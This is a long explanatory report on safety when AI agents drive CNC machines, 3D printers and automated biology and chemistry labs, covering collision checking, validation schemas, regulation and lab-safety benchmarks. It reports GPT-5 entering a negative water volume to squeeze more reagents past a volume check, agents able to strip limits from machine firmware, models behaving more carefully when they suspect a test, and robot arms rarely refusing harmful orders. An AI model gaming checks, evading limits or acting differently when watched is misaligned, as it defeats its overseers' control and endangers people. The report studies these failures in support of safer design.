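None of these checks apply when an owner gives the agent a command line instead. NJannasch.Dev's *Reviving a 4-Year-Old Ender 3 V2 with Klipper, Mainsail and Claude Code* describes how Claude Code logged in to an old printer's computer and handled the entire move to current software. In *Maslow + Claude Code?*, Wes reports that the agent downgraded the firmware on a hobby CNC machine after an upgrade broke one of the machine's functions. Both jobs required access to change the machine's own software, which also lets an agent remove any limits stored there. The owner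 can revoke the login after the repair, before the agent returns to routine printing.

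## AI-written programs for CNC machines

A bad command from an AI agent usually ruins a print on a desktop 3D printer, but a similar mistake on a CNC machine can drive a spinning steel cutter into a clamp. Glama's *ugs-mcp* describes a server that lets an agent send motion commands to a CNC machine, and its documentation opens with a warning that these machines can "injure or kill people". Software can check a machining program before it runs, but only against the information someone has entered about the machine that day, so guards and interlocks have to protect people from hazards the check doesn't catch.

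### Why cutting machines are less forgiving

A 3D printer's head lays down soft plastic and barely presses on the part. If it hits something, its small motors usually stall or slip. A mill has to force a cutter through metal, so its motors are strong enough to break whatever the cutter accidentally hits. Spindle motors on industrial mills often exceed 10 kW, and the moving parts can weigh hundreds of kilograms.

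The speeds are also much higher. The edge of a 50 mm cutter turning at 10,000 revolutions a minute travels at about 26 m a second (94 km/h), and if the cutter breaks, pieces can fly off at about that speed. A cutter can also pull a badly clamped workpiece loose and throw it. Between cuts, the machine repositions the tool with rapid moves. At 24 m a minute, an ordinary rapid speed for an industrial mill, the tool crosses a 20 mm clamp in a twentieth of a second, before anyone watching could press the stop button.

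A program that made a good part one day can be wrong for the next day's setup if the fixture has moved, the block of stock is larger, or the tool has changed. For example, if an operator fits a cutter 20 mm longer than the last one and forgets to enter the new length, every move will be 20 mm too low.

### A rapid move into a clamp

Suppose a clamp occupies the space from X 40 to X 60 mm and from Y 20 to Y 40 mm, and is 15 mm high. The program measures heights from the surface the clamp stands on. A cutter 10 mm in diameter has to get from one side of the clamp to the other:

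```
G21
G90
G0 X20 Y30 Z5
G0 X80 Y30
```

G21 sets the units to millimetres, G90 makes the coordinates absolute, and G0 is a rapid move. The last line has no Z value, so the tool stays 5 mm above the surface as it crosses.

A syntax check confirms that each command exists and that its numbers are correctly formatted, and all four lines pass. They would also pass a check that the coordinates are within the machine's travel. The *ugs-mcp* server checks for other mistakes, including cuts with the spindle off, missing units and cutting moves with a feed rate of zero. None of these checks can detect the clamp, because the file contains no information about it.

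A geometric check needs the dimensions of the clamp and the cutter. The cutter's radius is 5 mm, so during the last move it sweeps from X 15 to 85 and Y 25 to 35, at heights of 5 mm and above. Two boxes collide if they overlap on all three axes. The swept region and the clamp overlap from X 40 to 60, from Y 25 to 35 and from 5 to 15 mm in height, so the program fails the check.

The tool needs to rise before it crosses:

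```
G0 Z20
G0 X80 Y30
G0 Z5
```

These lines replace the last line of the program, and the cutter now passes 5 mm above the clamp. The order of the moves matters because if the agent combined the first two lines into `G0 X80 Y30 Z20`, the tool would climb while it crossed. On a straight path, it would be only 8.75 mm up when its edge reached the clamp. Many machines don't follow a straight path on a rapid move, because each axis runs at its own top speed.

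The corrected program is safe only if the clamp matches its description in the software. If the operator had used a 25 mm clamp without updating the dimensions, the check would have passed and the cutter would have hit the clamp.

### Proving that the path is clear

In May 2026, *Correct-by-Construction G-Code Generation* proposed using software to prove that the tool's path is clear before an AI-written program reaches the machine. The method uses separation logic, which computer scientists developed to reason about programs that change shared memory. Its main operator, written as an asterisk, joins two statements into one that is true only if they describe separate regions of memory. Lee (2026), in *Separation Logic for Verifying Physical Collisions of CNC Programs*, applies the same idea to physical space, where two objects cannot occupy the same place.

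The software divides the workspace into small cubes and labels each one as tool, stock (the material to be cut), environment (clamps and other fixtures) or empty. It then works out which cubes the tool would pass through on each move:

```
swept space = path ⊕ tool ⊕ margin
```

The symbol ⊕ stands for a Minkowski sum, which here means placing the tool's full shape at every point of the path and then thickening the result by a safety margin. A rapid move passes only if every cube it enters is empty. A cutting move may also enter stock, and the software then marks those cubes as empty to keep the workspace model current. Any move that enters the environment fails. With a 2 mm margin, the corrected move above occupies heights from 18 mm up and still clears the 15 mm clamp.

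The exact path of a rapid move is uncertain, so Lee checks the whole box between its start and end points. This is a sensible precaution, but it rejects some diagonal moves that would have missed the clamp. The May proposal's claim that its feedback contains no false positives is therefore too strong.

When a proof fails, the software finds the smallest box that contains all the conflicting cubes. It sends the language model the number of the faulty line, the limits of the box and an instruction to route the tool around the box. Without the margin, the box for the clamp above would run from X 40 to 60, Y 25 to 35 and Z 5 to 15. The model can work out from these limits how high the tool has to rise, which it couldn't do from a bare collision warning. The model then rewrites the program and the software checks it again, and this repeats until every move passes.

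The proposal has had very little testing. *Correct-by-Construction G-Code Generation* demonstrates only the first step, in which software reads the geometry from a design file. The software listed the 139 surfaces of a standard test part from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The paper leaves experiments on the full loop to future work. Lee works through small examples by hand, including a row of 11 cells in which a rapid move runs into a clamp.

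The test file also shows a gap in the method. It describes a part rather than a machine setup, yet the paper treats one of the part's cylindrical surfaces as a fixture. A real workshop would need a separate, accurate record of where its clamps are. The method gives the same record to the language model and to the prover, so if a clamp were misplaced, both would use the wrong position.

The proof accounts for servo lag, the delay between commanding a position and the machine reaching it, only through the margin, which the user chooses. If the machine strays further than that, the proof does not cover the path the tool actually took. The proof also does not cover cutting forces or whether the spindle is turning, so a cutting move with a stationary cutter would pass. Nor does it distinguish material to be removed from the finished part, so a cut straight through the part would pass because the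 tool would never enter a clamp.

Better information about the setup would help more than a more elaborate proof. An operator could measure the clamps with a touch probe before each job, or a camera could compare them with the digital model. Johann's trade article *From On-Control Programming to Collision-Free Machining* (2026) describes efforts to bring collision checking to the machine. *Few-Shot VLM-Based G-Code and HMI Verification in CNC Machining* (2025) proposes checking a program against the machine's screen, which shows tool status and alarms that a text-only model does not receive. This check could catch the wrong tool, but it would catch a misplaced clamp only if the machine could sense it.

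### How well agents plan the cutting

*MillBill* (2026) tests whether AI-planned programs produce the right shape, which the collision proof does not cover. In this system, a language model chooses the operations, cutters and cutting parameters but never writes coordinates. Ordinary geometry software calculates the tool path, simulates the cutting and reports errors to the model, which can revise the plan. The software keeps the best of up to three attempts.

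The researchers compared MillBill with agents that wrote their own code for calculating paths. Each system planned 100 parts, and a simulator measured how much of the finished surface was within 0.1 mm of the design.

| System | Surface within 0.1 mm | Surface cut too deep |
|---|---|---|
| MillBill with Qwen3.8-27B | 97.4% | 0.54% |
| MillBill without a language model | 97.0% | 0.77% |
| GPT-6 Astra writing its own code | 94.3% | 1.50% |
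| Claude Opus 5.5 writing its own code | 83.0% | 4.76% |
| Qwen3.8-27B writing its own code | 7.9% | 38.99% |

Cutting too deep is a worse error than leaving extra material, because another pass can remove material but can't put it back. Most of MillBill's accuracy comes from the geometry software, which does almost as well without an AI model. The small Qwen model alone produced usable results for only 82 parts, and its average score was worse than the 10.6% for an uncut block. The larger models made most of their mistakes in tool offsets and in converting coordinates for cuts from the side.

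The comparison somewhat favours MillBill, because GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5 had a budget of $2 per part and received no feedback from the simulator. At a stricter tolerance of 0.05 mm, GPT-6 Astra was slightly ahead, at 90.2% against 89.3%. Still, the results are a good reason to leave coordinates to ordinary software where possible.

A program with a high score can still be unsafe to run, because *MillBill* does not model clamps, check the toolpaths for collisions with the tool holder or account for a cutter bending under load. It also does not check whether the program stays within the machine's travel, and six of the 100 parts were too long for a typical machine. The researchers did not cut any metal.

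Published work closer to production mostly doesn't let agents control the machines. Panchal (2026), in *AI Agents On the Machine Shop Floor*, describes agents that quote jobs, schedule work and handle quality reports. *Physics-Grounded Multi-Agent Architecture for Traceable, Risk-Aware Human-AI Decision Support in Manufacturing* (2026) uses agents to advise people. Servers such as *ugs-mcp* already let owners give agents control of real machines, before anyone has measured how often agents crash them.

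### LLM-ADAM and the screening of print files

Software can also look for signs of trouble in a program without proving anything about it. *LLM-ADAM* (Eslaminia, Cai and colleagues, 2026) presents a check of this kind for 3D printers, which reads a G-code file before printing and predicts whether the part will come out well or have one of four defects: too little plastic, too much plastic, warping, or stringing (fine threads between parts of the print).

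The screen has three stages, each run by a language model. The first extracts settings such as temperatures and layer heights from the file. The second reads the manuals for the printer and material and lists the recommended ranges. Ordinary code then calculates how far each setting falls outside its range. If the manual recommends a bed temperature of 50 to 60 °C and the file sets 40 °C, the setting is 10 °C too low, a deviation equal to the full width of the range. The third stage uses this comparison and parts of the G-code to make the prediction.

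The dataset consists of 200 parts printed on two printers in two materials. For each combination of printer and material, the researchers used ten different settings for good parts and ten for each defect, then inspected every part by eye. They included good parts with unusual settings so that the models could not succeed by flagging every value outside its range.

As a baseline, the researchers gave a single model the G-code and asked it for a prediction directly. With a simple prompt, three models scored between 20% and 42.5% on a sample of 40 files, compared with about 20% for guessing. With a more careful prompt, the best model reached 59.5% on all 200 files. The three-stage version, which used GPT-5.4-mini to extract the settings and Gemini 2.5 Flash for the other two stages, reached 87.5%. Splitting up the task helped, but both models are now old, and newer ones might benefit less from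 this.

Most of the errors were false alarms. On the 40-file sample, the best version found nearly all the defects but accepted only four of the eight good files. Eslaminia and colleagues argue that this trade-off is reasonable because a false alarm leads to a review, while a missed defect wastes plastic and machine time.

That is reasonable when defects are common, and in this dataset 80% of the files were defective. Suppose 5 out of 100 files are bad, which is probably closer to ordinary use. A screen that catches all five but rejects half of the good files would raise about 52 alarms, and roughly nine in ten would be false, so owners would soon stop reading them.

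The software also saves space by keeping only the setup commands, the first three layers and the last layer of each file. This works for settings that stay the same throughout a print, but the models would not detect a fault that affected only the middle layers.

A successful proof covers every position on the tool's path, but it applies only to the modeled workspace and the stated property. LLM-ADAM, a statistical screen, can detect a bad combination of settings that no rule covers, but it can't guarantee that an accepted file is safe. It would also miss the clamp in the example above, because neither the G-code nor the manuals give the clamp's position. For a mill, the geometric check should therefore determine whether a program may run. A statistical screen is more useful for choosing which programs a person should look at first.

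### What machine-safety rules require

Machine-safety rules mostly allow for errors in a program, whoever wrote it. European rules require manufacturers to fit guards that keep people away from dangerous moving parts. If people need to open a guard often, an interlock must prevent dangerous movement while it is open. Most machines also need an emergency stop that overrides other commands, and releasing the button must not restart the machine.

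Manufacturers usually keep these safety functions separate from ordinary control. A mill's door switch typically acts through a safety relay or a dedicated safety controller, so G-code cannot switch it off. ISO 13849-1, the international standard for safety-related control systems, grades such functions by how often they fail dangerously. Its second-highest grade, performance level d, allows less than one dangerous failure per million hours. No published test of a language model comes close to demonstrating a failure rate that low, so an agent should not perform a safety function itself.

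The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) replaces the 2006 machinery directive. It applies from 20 January 2027 with no transition period, according to Hansato's guide for importers, *EU Machinery Regulation 2027* (2026). The regulation's essential requirements cover starting, stopping and the reliability of control systems. Under the requirement for protection against corruption, connecting another device to a machine must not create a hazardous situation. A computer running an AI agent is such a device, so manufacturers who offer remote control will have to consider what a faulty agent could send to the machine.

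The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* has stricter rules for some machine-learning systems. It lists six categories that need assessment by an independent body, two of which cover safety functions that rely on machine learning with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour", either as separate components or built into a machine. Software that decides whether a person is too close to the cutter might fall into these categories, but an agent that only writes cutting programs would not, because it does not perform a safety function. The regulation's list of definitions does not include "self-evolving", so it is unclear whether the term covers a model that stops learning before it goes on sale.

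Owners who connect an agent to an existing machine may have duties too. The regulation covers "substantial modification" by physical or digital means, and Baker McKenzie, a law firm, notes that people who modify machinery will have to assess the risk. But a change counts only if the manufacturer did not plan for it and it creates a new hazard or increases a risk. It must also require either new guards that involve altering the safety control system, or extra measures to keep the machine stable or strong. Adding an agent to a fully enclosed mill might meet none of these conditions. The regulation also excludes machines specially built for temporary use in laboratory research, but its exclusion for ordinary office machinery does not cover 3D printers.

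In May 2026, EU lawmakers removed machinery from the direct high-risk requirements of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. The stated aim was to avoid duplicating the machinery rules. The European Commission has until August 2028 to add equivalent requirements to the machinery regulation. In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, Ståhl and Romani (2026) object on behalf of European trade unions that this leaves a gap in areas like data quality and cybersecurity. They add that nobody knows how complete the replacement will be. The gap is partial, because the independent assessment of self-evolving safety systems and the general duties on guards and controls do not depend on the AI Act.

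In the United States, the federal machine-guarding rule, 29 CFR 1910.212, requires employers to protect workers from hazards such as rotating parts and flying chips. The lockout/tagout rule, 29 CFR 1910.147, requires employers to ensure that workers isolate a machine's energy supply, normally with a physical lock, before servicing it if an unexpected start could hurt them. The lock prevents an AI agent from starting the machine, just as it prevents a coworker from starting it by mistake.

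That second rule exempts routine, minor tool changes and adjustments during normal production, provided other measures protect the worker effectively. During this work, a worker's hands may be inside the machine when an agent is about to start the next job, so the door interlock is especially important. Neither rule covers a hobbyist working alone in a garage, where a small CNC machine may have no enclosure.

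## GPT-5 running experiments in Ginkgo's cloud lab

In February 2026, OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, a Boston biotechnology company, reported that robots had carried out tens of thousands of small biochemical experiments that GPT-5 designed to find a cheaper recipe for making proteins. GPT-5 filled in a design file, software checked the file, and programs written by Ginkgo's staff controlled the robots. GPT-5 never wrote commands for the machines, just as the model in MillBill never wrote coordinates.

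### The recipe and its price

Cell-free protein synthesis makes proteins without living cells. Technicians break open bacteria and keep the contents, called lysate, which include the machinery that reads DNA and builds proteins. They add DNA, salts, amino acids and a source of energy. The ingredients affect one another, so finding a cheap mixture takes many trials. The test protein glows green, so an instrument can measure the yield from its brightness.

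In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues describe six rounds of experiments over six months. The best recipe made the protein for $422 a gram, 40% less than an earlier benchmark of $698 from Michael Jewett's laboratory. It also yielded 27% more protein per litre. Both prices cover only the ingredients.

The figure of $422 a gram comes from tests in small tubes that people ran by hand after the robots had picked out promising recipes. In the robots' plates, where the mixture gets less oxygen, the same recipe yielded about a tenth as much protein, which would put the price at roughly $4,400 a gram. The recipes may not suit other proteins. Ginkgo tried one of them on 12 others, and only six showed up on a standard laboratory gel. In *Ginkgo co-founder Reshma Shetty on autonomous labs, AI-designed experiments* (Buntz, 2026), Shetty said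 that "you get what you optimize for". All of the paper's authors are current or former employees of OpenAI or Ginkgo, which sells the robots.

The table gives the size of each round and what changed. The paper numbers the rounds from 0 to 5.

| Round | Plates | Mixtures | What was new |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 146 | 7,502 | GPT-5 had no examples or earlier results |
| 2 | 32 | 1,656 | Results from the first round |
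| 3 | 64 | 3,586 | Some of the reagents GPT-5 had asked for |
| 4 | 48 | 3,211 | Internet, a computer, the benchmark paper, fuller data, better DNA and lysate |
| 5 | 62 | 4,244 | Little change in method |
| 6 | 128 | 7,809 | Experts' criteria for choosing designs |

The companies have published two different sets of totals for plates and mixtures. The paper's results section gives 480 plates and 29,527 mixtures, while its discussion gives over 580 plates and 36,000 mixtures. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) uses the larger totals. Neither document explains the difference. The plates in the table add up to 480, but the mixtures add up to 28,008.

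The paper reports "almost 150,000" data points, which fits 480 plates better than 580. Each plate tested 78 mixtures in four wells each, so 480 plates would give 149,760 readings and 580 would give about 181,000. The extra hundred plates may be repeats or follow-up tests. OpenAI also uses 36,000 for both mixtures and reactions, although each mixture went into four wells and so produced four reactions.

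### One plate from design to data

GPT-5 designed a whole plate at a time and wrote it as a JSON file, a text format for structured data. A simplified entry for one well might look like this, with volumes in nanolitres:

```
{"well": "F7",
 "base_buffer": 2000, "dna": 2000, "lysate": 5000,
 "ribose": 3000, "glucose": 1000, "water": 7000}
```

A validation schema then checked the file. A schema is a formal description of what a file may contain, and Ginkgo's programmers wrote this one with Pydantic, a Python library for checking data. It covered:

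- the format and layout of the plate
- the protein standards used for calibration, and the number and position of the controls
- the four copies of each mixture
- whether the lab had each reagent
- whether each volume was within the permitted range

The team asked GPT-5 for twice as many designs as the team needed because some failed these checks. In the first three rounds, another language model, prompted to act as a senior scientist, critiqued and scored the designs that passed. Higher scores were not clearly associated with better recipes, and costs kept falling in the next two rounds, when the team chose among valid designs at random. These results give little support for relying on one model to review another's experiments.

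Custom software turned each chosen file into a job for Catalyst, the program that runs Ginkgo's robots. The robots stand on carts. Each cart has one instrument and an arm that moves plates to and from it, and a track carries the plates between carts. One machine put the same buffer into every well. Another, which moves tiny droplets with sound, added the ingredients GPT-5 had chosen. After the DNA and lysate were added, each well was supposed to hold 20 microlitres, less than half a drop of water.

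A plate reader confirmed that the standards and the lysate were in the plate before it went into an incubator, usually for 20 hours. Afterwards a reader measured the glow, and software converted the brightness into yields and sent them to GPT-5 in another JSON file. GPT-5 analyzed the results, wrote a laboratory notebook entry and designed the next plates.

In *OpenAI’s GPT-5 autonomously ran 36,000 protein synthesis experiments*, Buntz (2026) describes the notebook as an audit trail for the model's reasoning. The notebook contains the model's own explanations, which may omit or misstate the reasons for its choices. The design files and the instruments' records would be better evidence for reconstructing an accident.

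### What passed the schema

OpenAI says the validation was meant to prevent "paper experiments", which look plausible in text but which robots can't carry out. A design that passed was well formed and executable but could still be pointless, as at least two were.

In one case, GPT-5 divided by a million instead of a thousand when converting nanolitres to microlitres. Every well on the plate contained only glucose and ribose and made no protein. The file was valid, and the robots did what it specified.

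The other flawed plate had overfilled wells. According to Smith and colleagues, GPT-5 tried to change the fixed volume of buffer to make room for more reagents, which took the total above 20 microlitres. Joy Jiao of OpenAI described what is probably the same episode in Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology*. She said that GPT-5 set the amount of water to a negative number to fit in as many new reagents as it could.

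The well above shows how a negative volume can pass a check on the total. Buffer, DNA and lysate take up 9,000 of the 20,000 nanolitres, which leaves 11,000. If GPT-5 asked for 13,000 of ribose and glucose and −2,000 of water, the volumes would still add up to 20,000. No machine can dispense a negative volume, so the well would receive 22,000. A rule that every volume must be zero or more would catch this, but someone has to anticipate the error to write the rule. Ginkgo's team updated the schema after the overfilled plate.

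The two accounts also differ on when people noticed the flaws. The paper describes both as discovered after the run, while Scientific American reports that technicians saw the negative volume and ran the plate anyway, slightly overfull. If the magazine is right, a person could have stopped an impossible design before it reached the robots but let it through. The extra liquid did no harm here, but a lab that handles hazardous materials should send such a file back.

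Smith and colleagues cite the two plates out of 480 as evidence that hallucinations were rare, but this error rate excludes designs the schema had already removed for detectable faults, and they do not report how many there were. Subtler errors could also have been mistaken for poor recipes, since thousands of mixtures yielded little protein anyway.

### Where the safety came from

The experiment was safe mainly because GPT-5 could not choose which protein to make. Ginkgo's staff supplied the DNA, so every successful reaction made the same green protein, a common laboratory standard. GPT-5 could change how much of it a well produced. The reactions were also tiny and contained no living cells that could grow or spread.

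GPT-5 could use only the reagents on a list that people had drawn up, in volumes that people had set. The schema enforced the list much as Trailor's hook enforced his allowlist of printer commands. This usefully prevented the model from ordering an unlisted chemical by mistakenly writing its name in a design file. But the schema's safety depended on what was on the list. None of the checks that Smith and colleagues describe covers what two permitted reagents might do together, or what the finished product is for. With different DNA, the same checks on layout, copies and volumes could approve a plate that made a dangerous protein. A self-driving chemistry lab also needs hazard limits, because ordinary ingredients can react violently.

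GPT-5 also did not write the Catalyst protocols, the programs that control what the instruments do and in which order. Smith and colleagues say they wanted the model to work on biochemistry rather than debug robot code. The restriction also meant that a bad design could waste a plate but could not send a robot arm somewhere new or change the order of steps.

### What people still did

Ginkgo's announcement described "minimal human involvement" (Ginkgo Bioworks, February 2026), but the paper's list of contributions suggests that people did a good deal of supporting work. Staff grew the bacteria, made the lysate and mixed the stock solutions. Eight people prepared and loaded materials or ran tests by hand, and six others monitored the lab remotely.

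People also fixed problems that GPT-5 could only point out. In the first round, GPT-5 wrote in its notebook entries that copies of the same mixture gave very different yields, with a typical spread of more than 40% of the average. Staff diluted some stocks so that the droplet machine could dispense them accurately and changed others that were forming solids. The median spread fell to 17%.

The decision most relevant to safety was which reagents to let GPT-5 use. It kept proposing ingredients that the lab did not stock, so the team asked it to rank them, bought those that suppliers sold, and added them to the reagent list. Several ended up in the best recipes. The team left out most of the enzymes GPT-5 suggested because they were not for sale. Availability was a reasonable filter for a project this harmless. In a riskier project, someone would need to assess the hazards of each new reagent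 in combination with everything already on the list, because the model can use any listed reagent on any plate without further approval.

### Internet access in the fourth round

In the fourth round, GPT-5 gained internet access, a computer with data analysis software, and the paper describing the recipe it was trying to beat. It also received more detailed data, including liquid-handling errors and actual incubation times. Costs fell sharply and yields rose. OpenAI emphasizes that the model set the new record within three rounds of getting these tools.

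The tools may well have helped, but Ginkgo improved the DNA and the lysate at the same time. Nobody ran the round with only one of these changes, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Shetty credited both in her interview with Buntz.

The new access also exposed GPT-5 to any instructions planted on web pages. Its output still had to fit the schema, so a misled model could have submitted a useless plate but not a different kind of experiment. This is a good reason to keep tight limits on a model's output when it gains access to a wider range of input.

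GPT-5 also received a copy of the schema. This can help productivity, because the model can test a design before submitting it, but it also lets a model see exactly what the checks leave out. A lab that shares its schema should therefore assume that the model could find the gaps, and should run the final check on a separate copy that the model cannot edit.

### OpenAI's earlier wet-lab study

OpenAI had already tested GPT-5 on laboratory work in which people carried out the experiments. OpenAI's *Measuring AI's capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) describes a project with Red Queen Bio, a biosecurity start-up, to improve a cloning protocol, which joins pieces of DNA and gets bacteria to copy them. In each of five rounds, GPT-5 proposed eight to ten variations, scientists tested them, and the results went into the next prompt. The best version, combined with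 a separate change to how the bacteria take up DNA, produced 79 times as many correct copies as the standard protocol.

GPT-5 had more freedom here than at Ginkgo. It could add enzymes and change temperatures, timing and the order of steps, and its improvements came from these changes. The scientists worked with a few reactions at a time, so they were much more likely to notice something odd than technicians loading hundreds of plates.

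OpenAI lists three precautions: it used a benign experimental system, limited the scope of the task, and observed the model's behaviour to inform risk assessments under its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks from its models. The first two made the study itself safe, but they do not restrict what someone else might do with a model that is good at improving protocols. OpenAI acknowledges that this ability may have implications for biosecurity, and says so again in its announcement of the Ginkgo results. Restricting other users requires safeguards in the model or in the laboratories that accept its designs.

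The project also tested a robot that takes protocols in ordinary English. A language model converts the text into actions, a camera system finds the equipment, and a planner works out the movements. When the robot ran one improved protocol, the gain over the standard method was 2.13-fold, close to the 2.39-fold gain when people ran it, but the robot's runs produced only about a tenth as many bacterial colonies. A robot that accepts free text can run a wider range of experiments than Ginkgo's schema allowed, so it is harder to specify in advance what it must refuse.

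### Ginkgo Cloud Lab

On 2 March 2026, Ginkgo Bioworks (2026) opened Ginkgo Cloud Lab, which offers remote access to more than 70 instruments through a web browser. A customer can describe a protocol in ordinary language to an AI agent called EstiMate, which assesses whether the robots can run it and gives a price. Runs start at $39, and by the summer the service was getting a handful of new inquiries a day, according to Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?*

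EstiMate checks whether the lab can run a requested experiment, which is roughly what the schema checked for GPT-5. This check does not replace customer screening.

Customers also have choices that GPT-5 lacked. Kortix's *Ginkgo Cloud Lab*, a set of instructions for AI agents, explains that a customer picks a protocol from the catalogue, uploads the sequences to use and submits the order for a feasibility report and a quote. A customer who uploads a sequence chooses the protein, which removes the constraint that did most to keep the GPT-5 experiment harmless. The feasibility report at least lets Ginkgo turn down an order before anything runs.

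The customer may also be software. The Cloud Lab's website lists an interface for agents (Ginkgo Bioworks), and Scripps AI Enablement's *Ginkgo Cloud Lab (Claude Skill)* describes a free add-on that lets Claude submit and manage protocols there. Ginkgo has also moved past the restriction on writing protocols. In September 2026, Chowdhry reported in *Ginkgo Bioworks To Build Autonomous Lab At Novo’s New U.S. R&D Site* that the company's systems can connect to agents that write them. When an agent writes the protocol, the lab has to check the sequence of steps as well as the plate layout.

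### How much people should direct

The developers' case for autonomy is mostly about scale. Shetty estimates that 99% of science still happens at the bench, with people moving liquids by hand, and thinks this share is far too high. GPT-5 needed about an hour to take in the data and propose new experiments. Jason Kelly, Ginkgo's chief executive, argues that automation also changes what research money buys. He says overhead such as staff, space and equipment makes up 95% of the cost today, while in an automated lab 90% would go on reagents, according to the summary of his figures in Sequoia Capital's *How Autonomous Labs Will Transform Scientific Research*. Jewett, whose benchmark GPT-5 beat, called the result "a pretty big deal" and hopes such labs will speed up the development of medicines.

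Le Cong, a Stanford professor who co-founded the laboratory software project LabOS, told GEN, a biotechnology magazine, that a self-driving lab is a bad idea. He wants people to set the objectives and constraints, manage the risks and interpret the results, while AI handles routine execution. He recommends telling agents to get human approval for any action not stated in the protocol. Such an instruction has the same weakness as Trailor's text file of rules. Ginkgo's schema enforced a stricter version of this rule in code by rejecting unlisted reagents.

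The two sides agree more than they seem to. Kelly compares his lab to a self-driving taxi, in which the passenger picks the destination and the computer drives. Cong uses the same comparison to explain human control. In NPR's *Scientists in 'autonomous laboratories' are starting to outsource work to robots*, Kelly and Shetty both say that people still have to provide the questions and the constraints.

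They differ more on how much checking the results need. Gerbrand Ceder's automated materials lab at Berkeley reported in 2023 that it had made dozens of new materials within days, then had to correct the paper after outside researchers questioned whether the materials were new. Scientific American cites the case as a reason for people to verify what fast labs produce. Ginkgo's protein was unusually easy to verify because it glows. Most biological questions have no such signal, and a model can run thousands of experiments guided by a misleading measurement before anyone looks closely.

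Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford, is enthusiastic about AI in research, but he told NPR that it could let people with little scientific training run experiments with questionable goals. The difficulty of doing biology has kept many such people out, and having a human direct the AI does not address this concern.

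## Safety limits for self-driving chemistry labs

A chemist beside a reaction may notice unusually vigorous bubbling, a stopped stirrer or the smell of solvent, and can turn off the heat before working out the cause. An unattended lab reacts only to what its sensors measure. According to *PREVENT* (2025), a mobile lab robot's lidar and force sensors cannot detect a vial, a contaminated glove or a small spill in its path. The robot may also drop a vial and continue its task without detecting the drop.

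Older automated equipment uses enclosures and interlocks to keep dangerous substances away from people, but *Rise of the Robochemist* (2025) notes that people must still set it up, supervise it and frequently step in. Cameras could take over some of this supervision. *Chemist Eye* (2025), from the University of Liverpool, describes a system that uses an AI model to monitor a lab for fires, accidents and missing protective equipment. However, many laboratory hazards are hard to see, such as transparent glassware (*LABSHIELD*, 2026).

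### How well models judge laboratory hazards

A lab could also rely on the model that runs the experiment to recognize danger. One early system, Coscientist (2023), used language models, equipment documentation, code and automated instruments to plan and perform chemistry experiments, as *Labference* (2026) summarizes.

Researchers at the University of Notre Dame and IBM built LabSafety Bench to test what models know about laboratory safety. It has 765 multiple-choice questions and 404 written scenarios with 3,128 open-ended tasks. In the open-ended tasks, a model lists the hazards in a scenario or predicts what a mistake would cause, and a grader compares its answer with a reference. None of the 19 models in the original study scored above 70% at identifying hazards. The best commercial models did well on the multiple-choice questions but had no clear advantage on the open-ended tasks. The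 open-ended tasks are closer to real lab work, where an agent isn't given a short list of things that might go wrong.

*LabOPBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 756 questions based on real laboratory records, such as photographs, instrument screens and spectra. The questions cover laboratory judgment in general, including what state an experiment is in and what to do next. Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest of the eight models at 45.8%, followed by GPT-5.5 at 43.6%, and the weakest scored 28.8%.

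People didn't do much better than the models. On a subset of 100 questions, five PhD-level participants averaged 45.9% and five undergraduates averaged 31.0%, while Opus 4.7 scored 43.7%. Stronger models have come out since and may well outscore the PhD group. The most common errors were misreading the evidence and recommending an action that conflicted with it. The second error is at least as worrying as the first in an unattended lab, because better sensors would not fix it.

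*onepot-Bench 0* (Wang, Tyrin and Boiko, 2026) found a similar weakness in 13 models. The leading models generally did well on basic questions about molecules but lacked much of the practical judgment needed to run reactions. Their safety behaviour also varied with how the question represented the molecule. Some models could tell well-known controlled substances from harmless compounds but did poorly on unfamiliar relatives of those substances, which suggests that they had partly memorized a list.

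Models that control robots can also complete a task unsafely. *SafeLab* tested five robot-control systems on simulated lab tasks, including liquid handling, operating instruments and moving glassware. For each of these three, the rate of safe completion was more than 30 percentage points below the overall completion rate. When the researchers replayed 50 runs on physical equipment, the simulator's safety verdict was correct for 86% of them.

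*SayDo* (2026) tests whether a robot's model notices a hazard that the instruction doesn't mention. Four of its six laboratory tasks come from LabSafety Bench scenarios. The warning might be on a label or in the sample records, and the only safe response is to decline and tell a person. In early versions, models often suspected a test when they met a hazard immediately, so one or two ordinary tasks now come first. If models are more careful when they suspect a test, scores from simpler benchmarks may overstate their safety.

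AI models do not reliably refuse even openly dangerous requests. *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison* (Popular AI, 2026) reports a September test in which GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and a third model controlled real robot arms. The models explicitly refused 22 times in 300 trials, and 20 of those refusals came from one model on one task.

### Operating limits

*Safe-SDL*, a safety framework published in February 2026, puts the limits outside the AI model. The model plans the experiment, a small trusted program called a safety kernel decides whether each step may go ahead, and a separate controller checks commands as the equipment carries them out.

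The first step is to define the conditions under which the lab may operate, which *Safe-SDL* calls its operational design domain, a term from self-driving cars. In mathematical form:

```
C = { x ∈ X : cᵢ(x) ≤ 0 for i = 1, ..., m }
```

Here x is the state of the lab at one moment, including temperatures, pressures, robot positions and stocks of materials. X is the set of all states the lab could be in. Each of the m functions cᵢ represents one rule and is zero or negative when the lab obeys it. C is the set of states that obey every rule. For a flask that must not exceed 80 °C, the function is c(x) = T − 80, where T is the flask's temperature in °C. At 75 °C, c(x) is −5, so the flask is within the limit.

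The framework's examples for chemistry include a maximum pressure of 80% of a vessel's rated bursting pressure, a cap on the total energy stored in the facility's chemicals, and a requirement that any two materials in contact be compatible. The compatibility rule covers a hazard that Ginkgo's validation schema apparently did not check for. Someone still has to fill in the compatibility table, and an autonomous lab that explores new chemistry will keep encountering pairs of materials that are not in it.

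### Trimming an unsafe command

A limit of 80 °C does not tell a controller how hard it can heat a flask at 75 °C. *Safe-SDL* uses a control barrier function for this, an established method from control theory that restricts how fast a system may approach a limit. It begins with a model of how the equipment behaves:

```
dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u
```

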